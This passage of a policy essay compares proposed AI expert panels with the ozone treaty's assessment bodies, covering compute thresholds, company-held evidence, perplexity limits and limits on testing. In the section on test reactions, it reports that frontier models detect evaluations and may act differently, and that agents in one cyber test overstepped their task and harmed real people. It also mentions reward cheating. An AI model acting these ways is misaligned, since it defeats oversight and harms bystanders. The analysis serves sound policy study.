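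A supermajority vote would probably achieve less than consensus, because a government that lost the vote could publicly record its reasons for ignoring the finding in a footnote. In AI, the government most likely to lose such a vote could be one that hosts leading developers. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members and declined to back the latest International AI Safety Report. A veto would have let it weaken either text, but under a supermajority rule it could still disown both, as it can now.

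Velasco and colleagues emphasize a different safeguard, separating assessment from regulation. They say this consistently makes experts more credible by insulating them from political pressure. UNSCEAR, for example, evaluates the effects of radiation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its findings to write safety standards. The brief doesn't test the claim against bodies that combine the two roles, and Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the new panel's secretariat. But the claim fits the ozone record well.

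The brief also notes a drawback, that a committee with no authority depends on others to act. UNSCEAR has the International Atomic Energy Agency to act on its findings, and the ozone panels have the parties to the Montreal Protocol. Separating assessment from regulation works best when there is a regulator to use the assessments.

### What could replace the ozone parties' commitment

The ozone panels did not need government approval because the parties had already committed, in Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, to regular reviews based on the panels' information. An AI panel would need governments to promise to ask it questions and consider its answers, which is less demanding than a promise to follow its advice.

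Governments could use the UN's annual Global Dialogue to send written questions to the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN could also formally request the independent annual report as an input to its own work. Either step would give the experts a body that asks for their advice, but the Dialogue has no binding limits for that body to review.

A treaty would go further. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention on AI, a broad agreement that also contains specific obligations on the issues where states already agree. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* recounts that the Montreal Protocol also grew out of a framework convention, one that required no direct action. Before states had agreed on any limits, an AI convention could create a panel and a duty to review its reports.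 However, negotiating even a weak convention could take years, and a protocol might not follow.

As a quicker substitute, a few governments that already regulate frontier AI could send joint questions to a panel and promise to respond publicly to its answers by a fixed date. This would need no treaty, and a government that ignored the answers would at least have to explain why. But it would leave out any government that didn't want to join, including some with the most influence over developers, whereas every country has promised to take part in the review under the ozone treaty.

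### One question sent to five bodies

To see the differences, suppose governments want to know whether a compute threshold like the EU's, set at 10²⁵ training operations, still covers the most dangerous models.

The answer changes over time because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model needs 10²⁵ operations when someone asks the question, then t months later an equally capable model needs about:

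10²⁵ × 10^(−t/24) operations

The last column of the table uses this formula. The times are rough estimates of how long each body would take after someone formally raised the question.

| Body | Likely steps | Months to an answer | Computing then needed, as a share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC-scale body | Members agree on an outline (6–8 months); authors write and experts review (10–12); governments review and approve (4) | 20–24 | 15–10% |
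| Oxford proposal, annual report | A working group reports (6); the expert committee drafts (4); governments vote (2) | 12 | 32% |
| Ozone-type panel | The parties adopt the question at their annual meeting; the panel writes its answer | 10 | 38% |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office asks; the panel collects data and advises | 3–6 | 75–56% |
| UN AI Panel, thematic brief | The panel takes up the question and publishes | 2–3 | 83–75% |

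The estimate for an IPCC-scale body assumes a much narrower report than the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The ozone figure comes from the latest HFC-23 request, which the parties made in November 2025 and TEAP answered in September 2026. The UN figure is based on the UN panel's only brief so far. The EU figure is closer to a guess, because the EU panel has hardly any public record.

By the time an IPCC-scale body finished its report, developers could train a model as capable as the original with about a tenth of the computing, well below the threshold. The report might be excellent, but the rule it assessed might have stopped working before it was finished. The Oxford plan could partly avoid this because its working groups could publish a preliminary report on an urgent topic in under six months, before governments voted on anything.

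However, the ozone route is slower than the table suggests. If a question comes up just after an annual meeting, the parties have to wait almost a year to ask it. Once the panel has answered, they wait about two months for their next meeting, and an adjustment takes effect roughly six months after they receive formal notice of it. Getting from the first concern to a binding change would take about 18 to 30 months. An AI version would need a way for governments to send questions between meetings.

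Working faster can also mean working with less evidence. A good answer compares how much computing went into recent models with what those models can do, and companies don't always publish either. The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand the information. The UN panel can only ask companies for it, so its brief might appear first but with the least evidence.

If the Commission changes the threshold, the European Parliament and member states have three months to object, which they can extend to six. A UN brief does not start any such procedure.

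Governments could shorten all these routes by deciding in advance how to respond. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for global limits on training compute and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains such a procedure. The head of a new international agency could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 governments approved it by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.

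This reverses the ozone arrangement, in which nothing changes until the parties act. It would be much faster but would also give the agency's experts regulatory power, which Velasco and colleagues warn against. Governments could keep the two roles apart by having an independent panel publish the estimate of algorithmic progress and the agency apply it. Even then, companies and governments would have a strong reason to try to influence the panel's number, because it would move the limit.

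## Where AI differs from ozone depletion

An AI panel that copied the ozone arrangement exactly would still have a very different subject. Governments could design the panel around some of the differences, but others would remain whatever they did. From the easiest to remove to the hardest, the main ones are:

1. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.
2. The companies that build frontier models hold the best evidence about them.
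3. No treaty obliges governments to ask an AI panel anything or to review its answers.
4. Researchers have no agreed quantity to measure.
5. Models can behave differently during tests.
6. Frontier AI is central to its makers and to national power, as CFCs never were.
7. People disagree about what it would mean to solve the problem.

The order is debatable, especially in the middle.

### AI changes faster

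Slow assessments work for the ozone layer because it changes slowly. The combined measure of chlorine and bromine will fall by less than 1% a year as it nears its 1980 level, so most estimates from 2022 are still useful in 2026.

According to the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months:

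| Time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 116 times | 4,096 times |

Nobody knows whether this trend will last four years, but even one year's growth would make many findings out of date. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the group's index, which combines many AI tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

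Assessors have trouble keeping up with this. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, warned that AI systems were likely to become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected in May.

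Supporters of the ozone model can reasonably reply that the four-year cycle is not essential to it. The Montreal Protocol sets only a maximum interval, and the UN panel has shown that experts can assess a narrow AI question in two months. An AI panel could publish short answers several times a year and keep its long reports for subjects that change more slowly.

A faster assessment panel would not make governments act faster. The ozone parties can take two years to turn a concern into a binding change, and a fast panel would help much less if governments handled AI at that pace.

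### Companies hold the evidence

Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. Scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, without needing permission from the factories. But much of the important evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies that build it, including how they train models, how their staff use unreleased ones, and what goes wrong.

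Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In October 2026, METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

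METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that read only public documents would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

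METR has since gained much better access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Giving METR better access doesn't necessarily give everyone else more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

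In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check a finding like this.

Evidence on ozone isn't completely open either. The technology panel's figure for feedstock leaks, which relied at least partly on industry, was much too low, and governments still can't agree on how to run new monitoring stations. So AI differs less from ozone on questions about factories than on questions about the atmosphere.

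Outsiders can also test AI models directly, which is the closest equivalent to sampling the air. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic released the model. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with earlier progress, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that view.

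Better rules could remove much of this difference. A law could give an AI panel's members the access that METR got by agreement, and the European Commission can already demand documents from companies and evaluate their models. People outside the panel would still have to trust its reading of evidence they couldn't see. Governments could make that easier by letting a separate team examine the same material, since much of the confidence in ozone measurements comes from different groups getting the same result.

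### No treaty

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their control measures and to convene experts before each review. No government has made a similar promise about AI. Much of what exists is voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says AI companies agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards and best practices. AISI is helping developers work out such practices, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI isn't trying to make them compulsory.

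However, the decision-makers a panel needs don't have to be members of a treaty. Several binding laws already raise recurring technical questions. The EU's AI Act depends on a threshold for training compute that will need updating. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

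Officials in all these places will have to decide what counts as a serious incident and what a competent auditor should check. They could all send these questions to one panel and compare its answers with their own experience.

The US Congress may add to the demand for expert advice. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a federal regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator that could block models would need expert advice on when to do so.

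The history of the ozone treaty also supports this reply, because it shows that assessment can come before an agreement. NASA, NOAA and their partners began their joint assessment in 1984, before governments had agreed even on a framework convention.

But unlike a treaty, each of these laws covers only one market, and the governments behind them haven't promised to review anything together. A developer outside those markets could ignore the panel, and so could its government. The panel's designers can set up a procedure for receiving questions, but the panel will have no common set of limits to review unless governments agree on one.

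### No agreed quantity

Ozone scientists can express the harm from each gas in tonnes of CFC-11 and the effect of a policy in years of recovery. The figures are uncertain, but governments accept both measures and use the first to set limits.

AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which stop being useful once models score close to the maximum. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. Random guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model in 2020 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. MMLU was useful for about five years, whereas scientists can still compare today's ozone with readings from Arosa in 1926.

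In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that might last longer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) published the company's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

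Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Researchers calculate perplexity by giving a model a text it hasn't seen and recording the probability, p, that it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) For a text of N words:

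loss = −(sum of ln p over all the words) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower numbers mean a better model.

Pachocki argues that training a good predictor produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods mainly put it to use. Perplexity can't saturate the way a test with a maximum score does, although it must have a lower limit, which nobody knows.

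Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss measures only the first main stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat for rewards.

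OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives more of the figures that Anthropic published:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
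| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable.

Under a limit of this kind, developers would also have a reason to game the measure by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to do something other than predict the next token. A CFC producer could lie about how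 much it made, but it couldn't change how much chlorine each tonne contained.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think an independent body could build a shared test text, catch the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, and could advance very quickly once it ended.

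Ozone scientists also had to correct their measures, twice in the case of methyl bromide, and they have never relied on a single measure. An AI panel could likewise report loss together with several tests of finished models, which would answer the objection that loss is an incomplete measure.

An unanswered objection to using perplexity as a measure of AI risk is that loss has no known relationship to harm. Ozone depletion potential measures damage directly, while perplexity measures an ability that might or might not lead to damage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The ozone panel can tell governments that ending a certain use would bring recovery forward by two years. An AI panel, however well designed, would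 need new research before it could tell them what a stricter limit on loss would prevent.

### Models that react to tests

A frontier model may change its behaviour if it detects signs of a test, whereas the ozone layer doesn't change when scientists measure it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) identifies evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as a concern. In AISI's testing, a frontier model often considered that it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

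A good test result is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, because the assessor can't be sure the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. It might behave just as well without the suspicion, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much to show this if the model recognized them all.

AI models can behave differently when they are being tested, as people can when they expect an inspection, and the best response is to rely less on tests. Atmospheric monitoring works partly because a factory can't hide its emissions by cutting them only during inspections. An AI panel could similarly collect evidence from models in ordinary use, such as incident reports and records of what agents did. Developers already monitor their models this way, often by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning.

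AISI thinks this kind of monitoring is getting harder, though. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it will do, records of ordinary use become less informative too. Models can notice unrealistic data or tool responses, so more realistic tests would help for a while, but better models may notice subtler signs of a test.

Testing AI models can also do harm, which air sampling almost never does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents with internet access went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A panel could require similar precautions from anyone who tests models on its behalf.

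Design can make testing safer and add other kinds of evidence, but getting a model to behave the same way in a test as outside it depends on progress in AI research.

### What the companies and countries stand to lose

Grundmann points out that CFCs were a small part of the world economy. The five companies that dominated production were large chemical firms with many other products, and they could also sell the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have little business apart from frontier AI.

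The two industries also differ in what a substitute would have to do. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and had no use for the chlorine in the coolant, so manufacturers could use a different chemical. Customers pay for AI agents partly because the agents can work alone for long periods, but that ability also makes an agent more dangerous if it pursues the wrong goal. There is no obvious substitute that would keep the benefit and remove the risk.

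The Issues in Science and Technology essay gives Edward Parson's conditions for getting honest help from industry, which suggest where an AI panel could still succeed. The first condition was that companies faced narrow problems too hard to solve alone. Keeping agents contained during tests seems to be such a problem, since AISI says its incident was one of several across the sector.

The halons in fire extinguishers are an encouraging parallel. Users could cut their halon use sharply just by changing how they tested equipment and trained people. Some of the worst AI incidents so far have also happened during tests, and developers could make those tests safer without giving up anything they sell.

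Parson's second condition was that experts had overlapping knowledge but different interests, so they could catch each other's exaggerations. The argument over perplexity worked a bit like this. OpenAI proposed a measure, and within two weeks a competitor who understood it had published evidence of its weaknesses. Researchers at rival companies sometimes cooperate too. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study of which training pressures make unwanted traits more common in models, has co-authors from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

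But the developers' interests are too similar on whether governments should restrict frontier AI at all. The technology panel dealt with a similar problem by recruiting mostly from companies that used CFCs. An AI panel could recruit from banks, hospitals and software firms that buy AI and would suffer if it failed. Their staff would know less about how the models work than refrigerator engineers knew about coolants.

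The third condition, that rivalry wasn't too strong, is the hardest to meet. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. A panel could probably get frank answers about secure testing or incident reporting, but not about the training methods that give one company its lead.

Parson also noted that cooperation could be easier in an industry with few producers and high barriers to entry. The first company to adopt a costly safeguard may lose business to the others, but if all of them adopt it together, the cost to each can be small. An assessment can help to coordinate them. Frontier AI has few producers, and some of their leaders seem to want such coordination. In September, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme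 Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026).

Statements like that are easier to make than to act on. Coordination also fails if one capable developer stays out, and that developer's government may want it to stay out. Altman and Brockman themselves write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security. Governments argued over which country's chemical companies would gain from the ozone treaty, but none thought its security depended on CFCs.

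A panel can be designed to avoid the subjects where rivalry is strongest. That would make it more useful on safeguards but leave it weakest on the questions where companies and governments have the most to lose.

### Tame and wicked problems

Grundmann thinks ozone is a bad model for other problems because it was unusually easy to define. Grundmann uses the distinction between tame and wicked problems that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made in 1973. A tame problem, such as solving an equation, has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have found it. A wicked problem, such as crime or education, has no agreed test of success. People argue about what the problem is, and governments manage it without ever finishing.

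On this account, protecting the ozone layer was a tame problem. Governments could either wait or regulate a known group of chemicals, and they could judge success by the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere. Climate change is a wicked problem because people disagree about which measure matters and what level is safe, and no government can simply ban carbon dioxide.

AI looks more like climate change than ozone depletion, and in some ways it looks like a harder problem. OpenAI says AI should "maximize human empowerment", but empowerment is hard to measure, and other people might not share that goal. Experts disagree about whether a loss of control over AI is likely or even plausible. The UN panel's first report also covers employment, human rights and child safety, and success in one area wouldn't mean success in another.

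Parson disputes part of this view, arguing that the ozone treaty's success didn't come from any "uniquely benign characteristics" of the issue. Governments were deadlocked for about ten years first. The Rand study of CFCs had estimated that American use could be cut by at most 25%, so the problem can't have looked very easy at the time. It became easier partly because engineers on the technology panel worked out how to solve it.

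Both arguments have some merit. Grundmann describes the ozone problem with the benefit of hindsight, but it did have a clear physical cause from the start, and ending CFC production was at least an intelligible goal. Better engineering made that goal cheaper to reach. It might also make AI safeguards cheaper, but it wouldn't settle what governments should want from AI.

For climate policy, Parson advised dividing the problem into pieces small enough for a technical group to handle. Supporters of an AI panel could do the same, since some questions about AI are fairly tame even if AI as a whole is not. For example, experts can find out whether a test environment keeps agents off the open internet, how often a monitoring system misses a harmful action, or how quickly the computing needed for a given ability is falling.

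Ozone scientists can add up the chlorine and bromine from every gas and calculate what each reduction does to the total. Nobody has a similar way to calculate how much a safer test environment and a better monitor together reduce the chance of losing control of AI. An AI panel could therefore answer every question governments sent it and still be unable to tell them how much safer they were.
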